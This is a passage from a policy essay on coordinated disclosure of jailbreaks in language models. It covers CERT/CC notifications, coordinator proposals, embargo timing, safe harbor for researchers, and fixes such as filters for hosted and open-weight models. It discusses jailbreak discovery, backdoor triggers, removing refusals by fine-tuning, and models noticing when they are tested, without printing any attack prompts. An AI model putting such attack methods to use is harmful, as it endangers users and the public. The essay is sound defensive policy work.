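| DeepSeek | March 6 | 50 days | March 27 | Not affected |
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI | March 6 | 50 days | None | Unknown |
| Meta | March 18 | 38 days | None | Unknown |
| X | April 8 | 17 days | None | Unknown |

Microsoft's Copilot is listed as an affected service, but Microsoft isn't listed among the companies notified. CERT/CC may have contacted it another way, or assumed that OpenAI would pass on the warning. X got less than three weeks' notice, about a third of what most other companies got.

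The note's text lists DeepSeek's service as affected by both jailbreaks, but its status table lists the service as not affected by the first. In its statement, DeepSeek called the first problem a traditional jailbreak that involved no real leak of internal information and no architectural vulnerability. It also promised to keep improving its protections. DeepSeek seems to have disputed what kind of problem it was without denying that the jailbreak worked.

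CERT/CC wrote in its note that various affected companies had provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak. But the note includes only DeepSeek's statement and doesn't identify any company that made a change. A business using Claude or Gemini could learn that somebody had found a problem, but not whether it still existed.

The version for security software is worse because it leaves out the companies marked unknown. CERT/CC explains in the file that such notes mainly identify companies, not specific products, and that the format supports only the statuses "affected" and "not affected". The file lists only DeepSeek, as not affected, so a program that relied on it would find no affected company for two jailbreaks that worked on most of the leading chatbots.

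This case still shows that a coordinator can accept a jailbreak report, contact competing companies and publish something whether or not they respond. Barton-Cooper's email to xAI produced no public record until he wrote about it himself. But the note does little for people who use derivatives. Someone running a fine-tune of one of DeepSeek's open-weight models would find no model version or test result in the note to help them decide whether the fine-tune was affected.

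### Proposals for a central coordinator

Two recent proposals would create a body that specializes in this work. Longpre and Appel summarize a 2025 paper by 34 authors that calls for an AI Disclosure Coordination Center. The center would accept standard reports about any kind of flaw in general-purpose AI. Its staff would pass them to everyone who could help fix the problem, including data suppliers, developers, websites that host models, application makers and government agencies. For sensitive flaws, it would set the publication date and handle requests for more time.

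Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse with a narrower subject and more authority. It would check who each reporter is, accept jailbreak reports year-round, and grade them by a standard that the leading developers helped write. Outside specialists would check whether the dangerous outputs were correct. The clearinghouse would notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After the embargo, it would help researchers publish, pay them from a fund that developers pay into, and report how long each developer took to fix its models.

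The clearinghouse would grade flaws independently, which would address the conflict of interest in letting developers rate their own. It would also publish repair times, which would give developers a reason to fix flaws quickly. But it is designed mainly for a few large laboratories. The Disclosure Coordination Center would be better suited to flaws in derived models, because its recipients include model-hosting sites and application makers. A coordinator could combine the two approaches: specialists would grade the original jailbreak, and other staff would trace and notify everyone who built on the model.

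CERT/CC could do some of this work without a new institution, especially now that FLARE-AI reports reach VINCE. Its staff already know how to bring competing companies into one case, but they would need more expertise to judge, for example, whether advice about a pathogen is accurate. The US government has called for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, and CERT/CC could contribute to one. However, a clearinghouse that covers only cybersecurity might not accept a report of a jailbreak involving biological weapons.

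### Cost, leaks, competition and liability

Testing and notification would be expensive. Notifying the seven companies in CERT/CC's note is manageable, but IBM's Granite 3.1 alone has 146 declared derivatives. Developers could pay for a coordinator, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest for bounties, but it might then hesitate to criticize them. Government funding could lapse, as the CVE Program's contract nearly did. Charging every large developer a fixed fee, regardless of what the coordinator finds, would probably compromise its independence least.

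A coordinator would also hold a collection of working jailbreaks that attackers would want to steal, a danger Longpre and colleagues acknowledge. FLARE-AI reduces it by not storing reports centrally, but a coordinator that manages cases for weeks or months has to keep some records. Each additional recipient also makes a leak more likely. If each has a 1 percent chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak is about 7 percent with seven recipients and 77 percent with 146. The 1 percent is only an illustration, but the added risk is a reason to send most derivative makers a general warning and share the working prompt only with people who need it to test a fix.

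Some companies may worry about competition law, since a coordinator would bring rivals together to exchange information about their products. In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. That should reassure companies sharing a jailbreak that helps hackers, but it applies less clearly to one that gets a model to give advice on poisons. Lawyers would look more closely at an agreement to withdraw products or delay releases than at a shared technical report. The coordinator could avoid most of the problem by sending everyone the same technical facts and letting each company decide separately what to do.

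Liability may be harder to deal with. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer's records of known risks could help people who sue it prove negligence. A company might therefore prefer not to acknowledge a report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave see evidence of this concern in OpenAI's April 2026 testimony for SB 3444, a bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm. OpenAI later withdrew its support after public criticism. The testimony shows that OpenAI cared about liability in general, but it doesn't explain why any particular report went unanswered.

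A coordinator could discourage companies from ignoring notices by keeping a dated record of each one. CERT/CC's note lists March 6 as the date it notified four companies that never gave it a statement, so it would be hard for them to argue later that nobody had told them. The same record might make companies reluctant to cooperate, and a voluntary coordinator can't force them to. Legislators could reduce that reluctance by limiting liability for companies that respond promptly, while leaving those that ignore a serious warning fully liable.

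### Who would tell the maker of a fine-tune

Suppose a coordinator confirms a jailbreak of an open-weight model, and someone known only by a username has published a popular fine-tune of that model. The base model's developer and the researcher who found the jailbreak usually have no private way to contact this person, and a public comment on the fine-tune's page could alert attackers first.

The website that hosts the fine-tune can best pass on a private warning, since its staff can normally contact the account's owner. Longpre and Appel include model hubs and hosting services among the recipients of their center's reports. A coordinator could send Hugging Face the name of the affected base model and ask it to notify the uploaders of every declared descendant. The uploaders wouldn't have to reveal their identities to the coordinator or the researcher.

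A short first message could name the base model and the general kind of flaw, explain how to request a test, and give a deadline for the uploader to respond. The coordinator could then share more detail with uploaders who have a plausible need for it. If nobody answered, the hosting site could arrange a test itself or mark the model's page as under investigation.

The site's messages would miss fine-tunes with no base_model tag, unless the coordinator had already identified their parent model. Uploaders may also not know who downloaded their models. A warning on the model's page might reach some downloaders when they next visit, but it would not help a company that hasn't checked the page for a year.

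Some uploaders shouldn't receive the details. A person who has deliberately removed a model's refusals is unlikely to restore them, and might use the jailbreak elsewhere. The hosting site would need to distinguish these uploaders from hobbyists who weakened a model's safety by accident. That would take some judgment and give the site a responsibility it may not want.

Operators of wrappers are easier to reach when they are direct customers of the model's developer, which can tell them that a fix is coming or that they need a new filter. If they buy access through a cloud provider, the developer could require the provider by contract to forward such warnings.

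### Legal protection for reporters

A researcher may hesitate to report a flaw to anyone, because requesting forbidden outputs usually breaks a developer's usage policy. Longpre and Appel add that some developers' terms prohibit reverse engineering or automated data collection, which researchers often need for serious testing. A developer could close the researcher's account or, in principle, take legal action.

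Longpre and Appel want developers to offer a safe harbor, which is a promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers unless there is evidence that the researchers broke the developer's rules for testing. The 2025 paper they summarize includes legal language that developers could adopt. Many companies already make a similar promise. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* found a safe-harbor clause in 67 percent of the policies that mentioned AI, compared with 18 percent of those that didn't.

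These clauses may not protect someone who reports a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers often exclude jailbreaks from the security programs that offer the protection. A researcher could be unsure whether a clause that covers testing a login page also covers asking a model for bomb-making instructions. Developers could remove this doubt by extending the clauses to jailbreak tests, even if they don't pay for the results.

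A promise from one company also doesn't bind another. Barton-Cooper's test involved seven developers, so he would have needed a promise from each to be fully protected. Testing a downloaded model on one's own computer avoids the risk of losing an account, though the model's license may have its own restrictions. An agreement among developers, perhaps through a coordinator, would make testing cross-model jailbreaks much less risky for the people who do it.

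Companies cannot exempt researchers from criminal law. A researcher who finds that an image model produces child sexual abuse material may commit an offense by saving the output as evidence. Of the 12 systems Longpre and colleagues compared, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on such cases, so FLARE-AI asks about them at the start. US copyright rules include limited exemptions for research on protected systems, but these address a different legal problem.

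New state laws may not help much either. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten bills on advanced AI and found that they regulate developers but offer no safe harbor to security researchers who use AI. Michigan's HB 4668, for example, would require large developers to plan for cyberattacks that a model conducts or assists. To comply, a developer might block a researcher who has a system owner's permission to look for vulnerabilities with the model, because the researcher's requests can look like an attacker's.

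Anonymous reporting gives researchers some protection while the law remains unclear, but it makes follow-up harder. A developer may need to ask which version the researcher used or request a retest after a fix. CERT/CC could act as a go-between. Both its form and FLARE-AI accept reports without a name, but the researcher would still need a way to receive questions, such as an email account created for the purpose.

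## Setting an embargo and deciding what to publish

Once a report has reached the people who can act on it, they have to agree on how long to keep the flaw secret. An embargo gives them time to prepare a fix, but everyone else unknowingly keeps using an unsafe product. An embargo is worthwhile only if somebody can build a fix or a filter in the time available, outsiders are unlikely to find the flaw first, and the people who know about it keep it secret.

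Jailbreaks are often easy to find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention research in which one of them combined simple, public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. If a model has a hundred working jailbreaks, keeping one secret for three months does little for safety. An embargo makes more sense if the developer can use the time to fix a weakness behind many jailbreaks, or if the embargoed jailbreak is much better than the ones attackers already have.

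### Meltdown and Spectre

The best-known failure of a large embargo involved Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks on computer processors. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions it will need next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain in the cache, a small store of recently used data. An attacker can recover secrets from these traces by timing how quickly memory responds. Meltdown could read the operating system's memory, mainly on Intel chips. Spectre made other programs leak their data, and worked on chips from Intel, AMD and Arm.

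Jann Horn of Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, reported Spectre to the three companies on June 1, 2017, and Meltdown soon afterward. Project Zero's usual 90-day deadline would have run out at the end of August. Changing operating systems and processors takes much longer, so Google gave the companies more time. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) still cites the two flaws as rare exceptions to the deadline. The companies eventually settled on January 9, 2018, for disclosure, more than seven months after Horn's first report.

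Intel and its partners told large customers and the makers of the main operating systems about the flaws at different times. Canonical, which publishes Ubuntu Linux, heard in November, and the FreeBSD project heard in late December. Theo de Raadt, who leads a similar project called OpenBSD, said it had received no private warning. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, later complained that Intel had kept Red Hat, SUSE and Canonical from working together until the last week of December, so each worked on its own fix. Smaller cloud companies, including Scaleway and Packet, learned of the flaws from the news and then shared what they knew with each other.

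The embargo ended early because Linux developers worked on the fix in public. In December outsiders could see them rushing through a large change that would slow computers down, for reasons that didn't seem to justify the hurry. On December 26 an AMD engineer asked them to exempt AMD's chips, explaining that these did not allow speculative memory references to reach privileged data. A knowledgeable reader could work out from this roughly where to look for the flaw. On January 2 the technology site The Register reported that a design flaw in Intel's chips was behind the changes. Google published the details the next day, six days ahead of schedule, saying that press reports and speculation had raised the risk of exploitation. CERT/CC, which had received no advance notice, published a note that day advising people to replace their processors, but soon withdrew the advice.

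Members of Congress asked why the government had been among the last to hear. Intel told a House committee that it hadn't informed US cybersecurity officials before publication because it had seen no sign of anyone exploiting the flaws. Google's parent company, Alphabet, said it had left the decision to the chip makers, as it normally does. Microsoft had told several antivirus companies weeks in advance because its fix could conflict with their products. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the companies Intel told early included Lenovo and Alibaba, which are both Chinese.

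At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in July 2018, Senator Maggie Hassan objected that the chip companies had known about the flaws for six months before they told the Department of Homeland Security. Joyce Kim of Arm said her company had concentrated on assessing the flaws and telling the customers it needed to work with on fixes, some of whom were in China. This is a sensible way to choose people to help build a fix, but it leaves out people who need time to protect themselves or to prepare advice for others. CERT/CC's note was a direct result of this omission.

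Outsiders also found the flaws during those seven months and reported them. Researchers at Graz University of Technology and at the German company Cyberus Technology independently discovered Meltdown, and the cryptographer Paul Kocher discovered Spectre. An attacker who found either flaw could have used it for months, and the companies keeping the secret might never have known.

### When a fix reveals the flaw

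In April 2021, two researchers from Dataflow Security broke into Google's Chrome and Microsoft's Edge at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest whose organizers pass the winning methods privately to the vendors. They used a flaw in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in both browsers. V8's code is public, and Google's developers published the fix there before sending it to Chrome's users. Another researcher, Rajvardhan Agarwal, found the change, worked out what it was for, and posted a working exploit on April 12. Google released the fixed Chrome the next day and acknowledged reports that exploits were already in use. Other browsers built on the same code still had to add the fix. The damage was limited because an attacker needed a second flaw to get out of the browser and take over the computer.

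Agarwal needed skill and a few days. Silvanovich argues that AI has since made this work so quick that defenders should assume attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as its patch appears. For years, Project Zero held back technical details for 30 days after a patch to give users time to install it. She now thinks the delay doesn't protect users and instead puts them at risk by creating a false sense of secrecy.

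Open-weight models have the same problem. If Moonshot published a repaired Kimi K2.6, attackers could download both versions, send them the same few thousand prompts, and look for requests that only the old version answers. Those requests would probably work on old copies and many fine-tunes. With a hosted model, attackers can see that a prompt has stopped working, but they can't keep the old version to study.

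### FIRST's guidelines and OpenAI's plan

FIRST, the international association of incident response teams, issued guidelines in 2017 for disclosures that involve many parties and revised them in 2020. It advises companies to build working relationships and publish security contacts before anything goes wrong, since trust is hard to establish during an emergency. A company that finds a flaw in its product should work out who supplied the faulty component and who else uses it, because suppliers and downstream vendors often miss each other's warnings. Everyone involved should agree on a timetable and tell each other about any changes to it. A coordinator can help when the parties don't know one another or can't agree.

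FIRST also advises participants to prepare in case the embargo fails. They should have a statement and interim advice ready, know who will contact whom, and respond quickly if the details come out. The chip makers had made most of these preparations by January 2018, but many of the people who needed their advice had never heard of the problem.

OpenAI has proposed a more detailed plan, based on a two-month response to serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes the plan's five stages. Maintainers and researchers first confirm the flaw and test a fix, partly by using AI models to look for ways around it. Organizations that need time to adapt the fix or write filters are notified next, then governments, then a wider group of distributors and operators. After the patch ships, the responders publish guidance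 and continue to help.

Under OpenAI's plan, the maintainers decide whom to notify early based on an organization's role in protecting others, how long it needs to act, and whether it can handle sensitive information. These criteria are better than customer size, and they would have put CERT/CC on Intel's list. Each recipient gets only the details it needs for its job. A hosting company might get signs of an attack to look for in its logs, while someone testing a fix might get a working exploit. OpenAI warns, however, that even limited details can reveal a vulnerability, and it has asked others how to weigh early notice against the risk of a leak.

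Project Glasswing gives selected organizations access to Anthropic's Mythos model to find vulnerabilities. These partners originally had to keep their findings inside the program. Some lawmakers worried that the restrictions would hinder defenders outside it, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. In May 2026 Anthropic began letting partners share findings with regulators, open-source maintainers and others, provided they followed responsible disclosure standards (Quartz, 2026).

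### How many parties can keep a secret

If each party has the same illustrative 1 percent chance of leaking, now over a 90-day embargo, and the parties behave independently, the chance that all n parties keep the secret is 0.99ⁿ. If the risk builds up evenly over time, a 30-day embargo is much more likely to hold.

| Parties told | Secrecy holds for 90 days | Secrecy holds for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
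| 5 | 95% | 98% |
| 100 | 37% | 72% |
| 400 | 2% | 26% |

Nobody has good data on the true rate, but if it is close to this one, a private mailing list that includes all several hundred affected parties can't stay secret for long.

Real leaks aren't independent. An intruder who breaks into a shared mailing list gets every recipient's copy at once, and one who breaks into an AI service that many recipients use to analyze the report might too. A public patch can reveal the flaw even if every recipient keeps it secret. Recipients also influence one another, because someone who believes the news is about to break has less reason to stay quiet.

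This kind of dependence can also make secrecy more likely. Imagine that half of all embargoes are run so well that nobody leaks, and that in the other half each party has a 2 percent chance of leaking. The average is still 1 percent per party. But with 100 parties, secrecy holds in 57 percent of cases, compared with 37 percent if every party had a 1 percent chance, because the leaks are concentrated in the badly run half. A coordinator can't tell in advance which kind of embargo it has, so it should still keep the list of parties short.

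Two other problems do make the table too optimistic. Each "party" may be a company that passes the report to dozens of employees and contractors. The table also leaves out rediscovery. If an outsider has a 20 percent chance of independently finding the flaw during the embargo, the figure for five parties over 90 days falls from 95 to 76 percent.

### Why software embargoes are getting shorter

AI models are making rediscovery more likely. In the PHP case, the security company Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find one of the flaws, and another company, Wiz, independently found both. Anthropic reports in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that it is seeing more vulnerabilities that somebody else has also found, and that it no longer expects a flaw to stay private for 90 days.

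Anthropic is therefore shortening the deadlines for vulnerabilities that it finds in other people's software. This policy doesn't cover jailbreaks of Claude.

| | Until the end of 2026 | Reports from January 1, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of high and critical vulnerabilities | 90 days | 30 days |
| Publication of other vulnerabilities | 90 days | 45 days |
| Contacting a coordinator if the maintainer doesn't reply | 30 days | 15 days |
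| Wait between a patch and the full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |

If attackers are already using a vulnerability, the deadline is still seven days. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a maintainer who is making progress a further 14 days in ordinary cases, and seven if the flaw is being actively exploited. Flaws in critical infrastructure or technical standards can have longer timetables. When a finding affects many projects at once, Anthropic aims to give every maintainer the information and support they need before the finding becomes public. Of the cases the policy covers, this is the closest to a flawed base model, and the policy sets no number of days for it.

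Project Zero is moving more gradually. Under the policy it adopted in November 2026, it publishes a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a fix exists. The limit falls to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Vendors had warned that a sudden change could expose users to unfixed flaws, and that companies with no hope of meeting the deadline might stop trying. Unlike Anthropic, Project Zero doesn't give less severe flaws more time. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much harm a flaw can do, but not how likely attackers are to find it. That is true, but a longer deadline for minor flaws lets maintainers who can't fix everything at once start with the dangerous ones.

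A shorter deadline doesn't produce more people to write fixes. By November 2, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to open-source projects and knew of 629 patches, about 12 percent. Many of the reports were recent, so the share should rise, but some high-severity and critical reports had already passed the old 90-day deadline unpublished. Earlier in the year, VulnCheck had noticed that ten findings were overdue and wondered whether Anthropic would follow its own policy. In November, Anthropic gave maintainers of the overdue projects another 30 days. Vendors feel less pressure from a deadline that the finder doesn't enforce, though publishing hundreds of unpatched flaws on schedule could have been worse.

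Handling flaws privately also takes work. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for large open-source projects, wrote in April that their processes were "bursting at the seams" because of the number of reports (*Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, 2026). Those projects already limited embargoes to 90 days. If a flaw is easy to find with a public AI model, maintainers may do better to fix it in the open, where more people can help.

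A 30-day embargo seems achievable for jailbreaks of hosted models. Anthropic dealt with the jailbreak of Fable 5 in about three weeks, though it had an unusually strong reason to hurry.

### Transluce's policy and the AEF-1 standard

Transluce has one of the few disclosure policies written specifically for flaws in AI systems. Its August 2026 version separates security vulnerabilities from behavioral flaws. A problem counts as a security vulnerability if people widely agree that it is undesirable, malicious users could soon do concrete harm with it, and a specific and feasible technical fix exists. The category includes ordinary security holes and a small number of severe safeguard weaknesses, such as jailbreaks that are universal or that help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

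Transluce generally reports these flaws to the developer first and publishes within 60 days. It will wait longer only if both sides agree and the developer is making a genuine effort. If the flaw might also affect other systems, Transluce may tell their developers and the companies that host them.

Most other problems are behavioral flaws, including flattery, manipulation, hate speech and a model's tendency to notice when someone is testing it. Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would help the public. If a chatbot encourages users' delusions, for instance, publicity would help people choose a safer product and barely help attackers, while an embargo would mostly protect the developer's reputation.

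The distinction is sound, but requiring a feasible fix causes problems with open-weight models. A universal jailbreak of Kimi K2.6 is as dangerous as one of a hosted model, and nobody can repair the downloaded copies. A strict reading of Transluce's definition would exclude this jailbreak from the security category and from the 60-day limit. An exception partly covers this gap by letting Transluce withhold details that would mainly help malicious people, "especially for open weight models" and other systems that nobody can feasibly patch. It would be clearer to classify flaws by the harm they could do, then set the length of the embargo based on whether a fix is available.

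Transluce may also skip the advance warning if a developer offers researchers no safe harbor or has a record of retaliating against them. This gives developers a reason to treat researchers fairly, but people who run fine-tunes of the developer's models would lose their warning too. If Transluce signs a confidentiality agreement to get special access, the agreement can override the policy. Transluce promises to follow the policy's spirit in such cases as far as the agreement allows.

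Transluce intends this policy to meet requirement 5.4 of AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, which requires evaluators to have such a policy. Transluce presented the Forum's launch event, as its *AI Evaluator Forum* shows, so its adoption of the standard is weak evidence that other evaluators will adopt it.

A published policy helps only if the evaluator is free to carry it out. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1's conflict-of-interest rules have large gaps. For example, the employment check misses pending job offers, and the rules can't stop a developer from using future access as leverage. Bak-Coleman writes about evaluation findings, but the same pressure could affect disclosure. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back may keep agreeing to extend the embargo. A fixed limit, with a public explanation for every extension,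 would make this easier to notice. More than 100 signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) ask that evaluators working inside AI companies keep full editorial control and be open about their methods, findings and terms of access.

### How much detail to publish

A flaw can be published in stages. In 2025 Project Zero began announcing that it had reported a vulnerability within about a week of doing so. Willis (2025) said the notice would name the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline. This lets companies that build on the product ask their supplier what is coming. Project Zero holds back the technical details and any demonstration code until later, according to iTnews' *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements*. For a model, a public notice could contain much the same information as a coordinator's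 short first message to the uploaders of fine-tunes, plus a publication date.

Anthropic reveals even less at first. For each vulnerability, it publishes a hash, a short string computed from the full description. Nobody can practically work backward from the hash to the description. When Anthropic later publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. A researcher could do the same with a jailbreak, to prove what they had found and when without revealing the prompt. They would need to add random characters before computing the hash, or an attacker could guess likely prompts and check each one against it. A hash doesn't warn users, so it can't replace a notice.

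The finder of a software flaw can usually publish everything once most users have the patch, but there are good reasons to withhold some jailbreak material permanently. The harmful answers may be dangerous by themselves, and the prompt may still work on old copies of the model. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, points to an essay in which its Canadian counterpart argues for maximum transparency about the purpose and methods of evaluations, but would withhold weapons-related data and insights into jailbreaks. The Canadian institute is worried about contamination as well as misuse. Contamination happens when developers train models on published test material and the models then pass the test without being any safer.

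Transluce may hold back some of its attack prompts even from the developer. If the developer sees 50 of 100 prompts and then announces a fix, Transluce can use the other 50 to check whether the fix blocks the technique or only the wording in the report. Anyone running a fine-tuned version of the model also needs a way to test it. A coordinator could run the hidden prompts on request and send back the success rate without sharing the jailbreak.

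### Three kinds of flaw and three ways to give notice

The right way to disclose a flaw depends on who can fix it. A jailbreak might affect a hosted model with 400 wrappers, an open-weight model with 146 declared derivatives, as IBM's Granite 3.1 has, or the models of seven developers. A coordinator could privately send the full report to everyone affected on the first day, notify those who can build a fix before telling the others, or immediately warn the public without describing the method.

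| Jailbreak | Full private notice to everyone | Staged notice | Immediate warning without details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, 400 wrappers | 2% chance of secrecy, and the wrappers can't repair the model | The developer repairs the model first, and wrappers hear shortly before it changes | Operators can switch off risky tools, but attackers know to start looking |
| Open-weight model, 146 derivatives | 23% chance of secrecy, and undeclared derivatives hear nothing | The developer and hosting companies prepare filters and tests before derivative makers hear | Reaches some operators whom nobody could list, but attackers can search their own copies unseen |
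| Seven developers' models | 93% chance of secrecy, and everyone can start at once | Developers who hear late have less time | Users can't do much until they know which models are affected |

For the hosted model, staged notice is clearly best. The developer can repair every wrapper's model at once, so telling 400 operators how the jailbreak works would add a large risk of a leak for little benefit. Operators need a few days' warning only if the repair will change how their products behave, as Anthropic's new classifier did when it blocked more coding requests that were harmless. Customers usually have nothing to install, so the finder has little reason to wait 30 days after the repair before describing the technique, unless a cloud provider still offers the old version. If attackers are already using the jailbreak, or the developer misses the deadline, a public warning is better because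 it lets operators decide whether to turn something off.

An embargo does less for the open-weight model, because most copies will still have the flaw when it ends. It should be short, perhaps two or three weeks, and the developer should use it to prepare a filter, a test and clear advice. Companies that host the model for others should hear first, since each can protect many users at once. The coordinator should then warn everyone else publicly, in general terms, but withhold the working prompt. The warning may lead attackers to search for the jailbreak, but anyone with a downloaded copy can fine-tune the refusals away instead. Secrecy mainly protects those who run the model inside a product, such as a law firm's chatbot, where outsiders can send prompts but can't change the weights. These operators also need the warning, because without it they won't know to add a filter.

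Secrecy matters much more for a backdoor in an open-weight model, because an attacker can't easily guess the trigger phrase. The remedy may be to stop using the model, which a coordinator can recommend on the first day without revealing the phrase.

All seven developers whose models are vulnerable to the jailbreak should get the full report on the same day and agree on one publication date. Otherwise the first to announce a fix could alert attackers to the flaw in the other six developers' models, much as the public change to V8 alerted Agarwal. CERT/CC's 2025 disclosure did not meet this standard, because X heard about a month after most of the others. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* proposed that developers tell each other about significant risks and how to mitigate them. Bounty terms, however, can forbid a researcher from telling other developers.

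After that, each developer has to notify its own customers and the makers of derived models in stages. Seven developers can probably keep the flaw secret for a month, but not if each immediately tells a hundred customers. The publication date also can't depend on the slowest of the seven. If one of the models is open-weight, some copies will never get the fix, so holding out for all of them would leave users of the other six models waiting indefinitely.

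## Fixing the original and its derivatives

When Claude Fable 5 came back online in July 2026, every product that called it got Anthropic's new classifier at once, without any work by the operators. A repaired Kimi K2.6 would spread much more slowly. Moonshot could update its own service the same day, but most people with downloaded copies would have to install the new version themselves, and a company that had fine-tuned the old one might have to repeat that work.

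### The possible fixes and who receives them

A developer or operator can respond to a jailbreak in six main ways. The times in the table are rough.

| Fix | Who can apply it | Time needed | Who gets it without acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| New filter on prompts or answers | Whoever runs the model or the product | Hours to weeks | Every wrapper that uses the filtered service |
| Changed system prompt | Whoever writes the product's instructions | Minutes to days | Users of that product |
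| Further training | Anyone with the weights and enough computing power | Days to months | Wrappers that follow the newest version |
| Replacement model | The developer supplies it, and operators may have to switch | Days if a safer model exists, otherwise months | Wrappers that the developer moves automatically |
| Restricted access, such as identity checks or fewer tools | Whoever hosts the model | Hours to days | Everyone who uses that host |
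| Withdrawal | Whoever hosts the model | Hours | Every wrapper on that host, which stops working |

None of these fixes automatically changes a fine-tune or a merge that someone already runs on their own computers. A distilled student never receives a fix made to its teacher, because it is a separate model with its own parameters.

The fastest options are often the weakest or the most disruptive. A new system prompt takes minutes to write, but the safety reminder Tan and colleagues tested lowered their jailbreaks' success rate by only a few percentage points. Withdrawing a model stops the jailbreak on that service, but customers also lose the model for everything else they were using it for. A filter is usually the best first response, since the developer can add it without changing the model and remove it later if the model improves.

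### Hosted models and pinned versions

A developer's fix to a hosted model doesn't always reach every wrapper. Developers often let customers choose between a general name, which always leads to the newest version, and a dated version that stays the same. Choosing the dated version is called pinning. A company that has spent months testing a medical assistant has good reason to pin its model, because an update could change the assistant's answers. But if the developer fixes a jailbreak by retraining the model, the company's pinned version will still have the flaw.

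A filter can still protect customers pinned to an older version, because it runs outside the model and the developer can put it in front of every version it hosts. It can also cover fine-tunes that customers have made through the developer's service, which retraining the base model would leave unchanged. The developer can only do this where it controls the service. A cloud company that resells the model may have to add the filter too.

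The developer should say which dated versions have the fix, and whether the fix is in the model or in a filter. It can also set a date for retiring the flawed version, which forces operators to switch to the new version but gives them time to test it first.

### Copies that people have downloaded

The developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw or repair other people's copies after release, but the owner of each copy can still repair it. F5, a security company, said in August 2026 that only closed-weight models can truly be withdrawn or repaired after release, which is correct only about what the developer can do.

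A program that loads a model by name from Hugging Face normally gets the current files, so an uploader can deliver a fix to these programs by replacing the files, without contacting anyone. Security teams often advise against loading models this way, since an attacker who takes over the uploader's account could replace the files too. Operators who follow this advice pin an exact version or keep a local copy, so they have to notice the fix and install it manually.

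Replacing a large model takes a lot of work. F5 puts Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each. Anyone who made a quantized copy has to remake it from the repaired weights. A fine-tuner who still has the data can repeat the training on the repaired base, but the new fine-tuning may weaken refusals again. An adapter is easier to move because it is a separate file that the operator can try on the repaired base. It may not work as well there, since its maker trained it to adjust the old parameters.

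Many owners won't do any of this. Developers were still downloading vulnerable copies of Log4j four years after a free fix came out, and upgrading Log4j was much simpler than repeating a fine-tune.

### Filters trained on a few examples

A developer can build a useful filter from a single example of each type of jailbreak. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) used six known jailbreak methods against GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each protected by a filter that checked prompts. They took one successful prompt for each method and had another language model make 1,000 attempts at writing similar ones. They trained the filter on these prompts and on harmless requests. They tested it on new prompts made by the same methods and on variants an attacker might try next, such as the same request in a different code.

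The trained filter reduced the attack success rate by 99.6 percent on the original methods and 93.6 percent on the variants. Across both sets of tests, the average success rate was about 12 percent when the researchers trained the filter only on the observed prompts, and about 1.3 percent when they added the generated ones.

Peng and colleagues also tested a simpler defense, in which a language model wrote text patterns that matched the known jailbreaks. With one example per method, these patterns cut the original attacks' success rate by a factor of more than 15, but they did much worse on variants. A developer who tested only the reported methods might have thought the two defenses were about equally good.

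The trained filter barely increased refusals of harmless requests. Peng and colleagues had adjusted it to keep the refusal rate unchanged. They acknowledge that the result may be somewhat optimistic, because the harmless requests used for training and testing came from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations.

*HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that Llama Guard, a filter from Meta, blocked 1.37 percent of 805 ordinary requests and 2.2 percent of 1,000 harmless requests chosen to look suspicious. At the lower rate, a service that receives a million harmless requests a day would wrongly refuse 13,700 of them. Two other filters blocked at most 0.2 percent of either set but let more attacks through. *HE-Guardrail* also reports that filters remain weak against jailbreaks spread over several messages, even when the filters examine the whole conversation.

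A low success rate may still be too high for the most dangerous requests. If each attempt had an independent 1.3 percent chance of working, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have a 48 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Peng and colleagues suggest relying on rapid response mainly where each failure does little harm, so that the developer can notice and block the attacks before the damage adds up. If a single answer could help someone make a weapon, a filter trained after the first success comes too late. They also warn that an attacker who knows how the developer builds its filters may be able to design jailbreaks around them.

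Filters have a big advantage for derivatives because they work on text and don't depend on a model's parameters. A law firm could put the base model developer's filter in front of its own fine-tune without retraining anything. The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would host shared datasets for training such filters. Small operators would probably benefit most, since they see too few attacks to collect their own examples.

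### Whether fixing jailbreaks takes days or years

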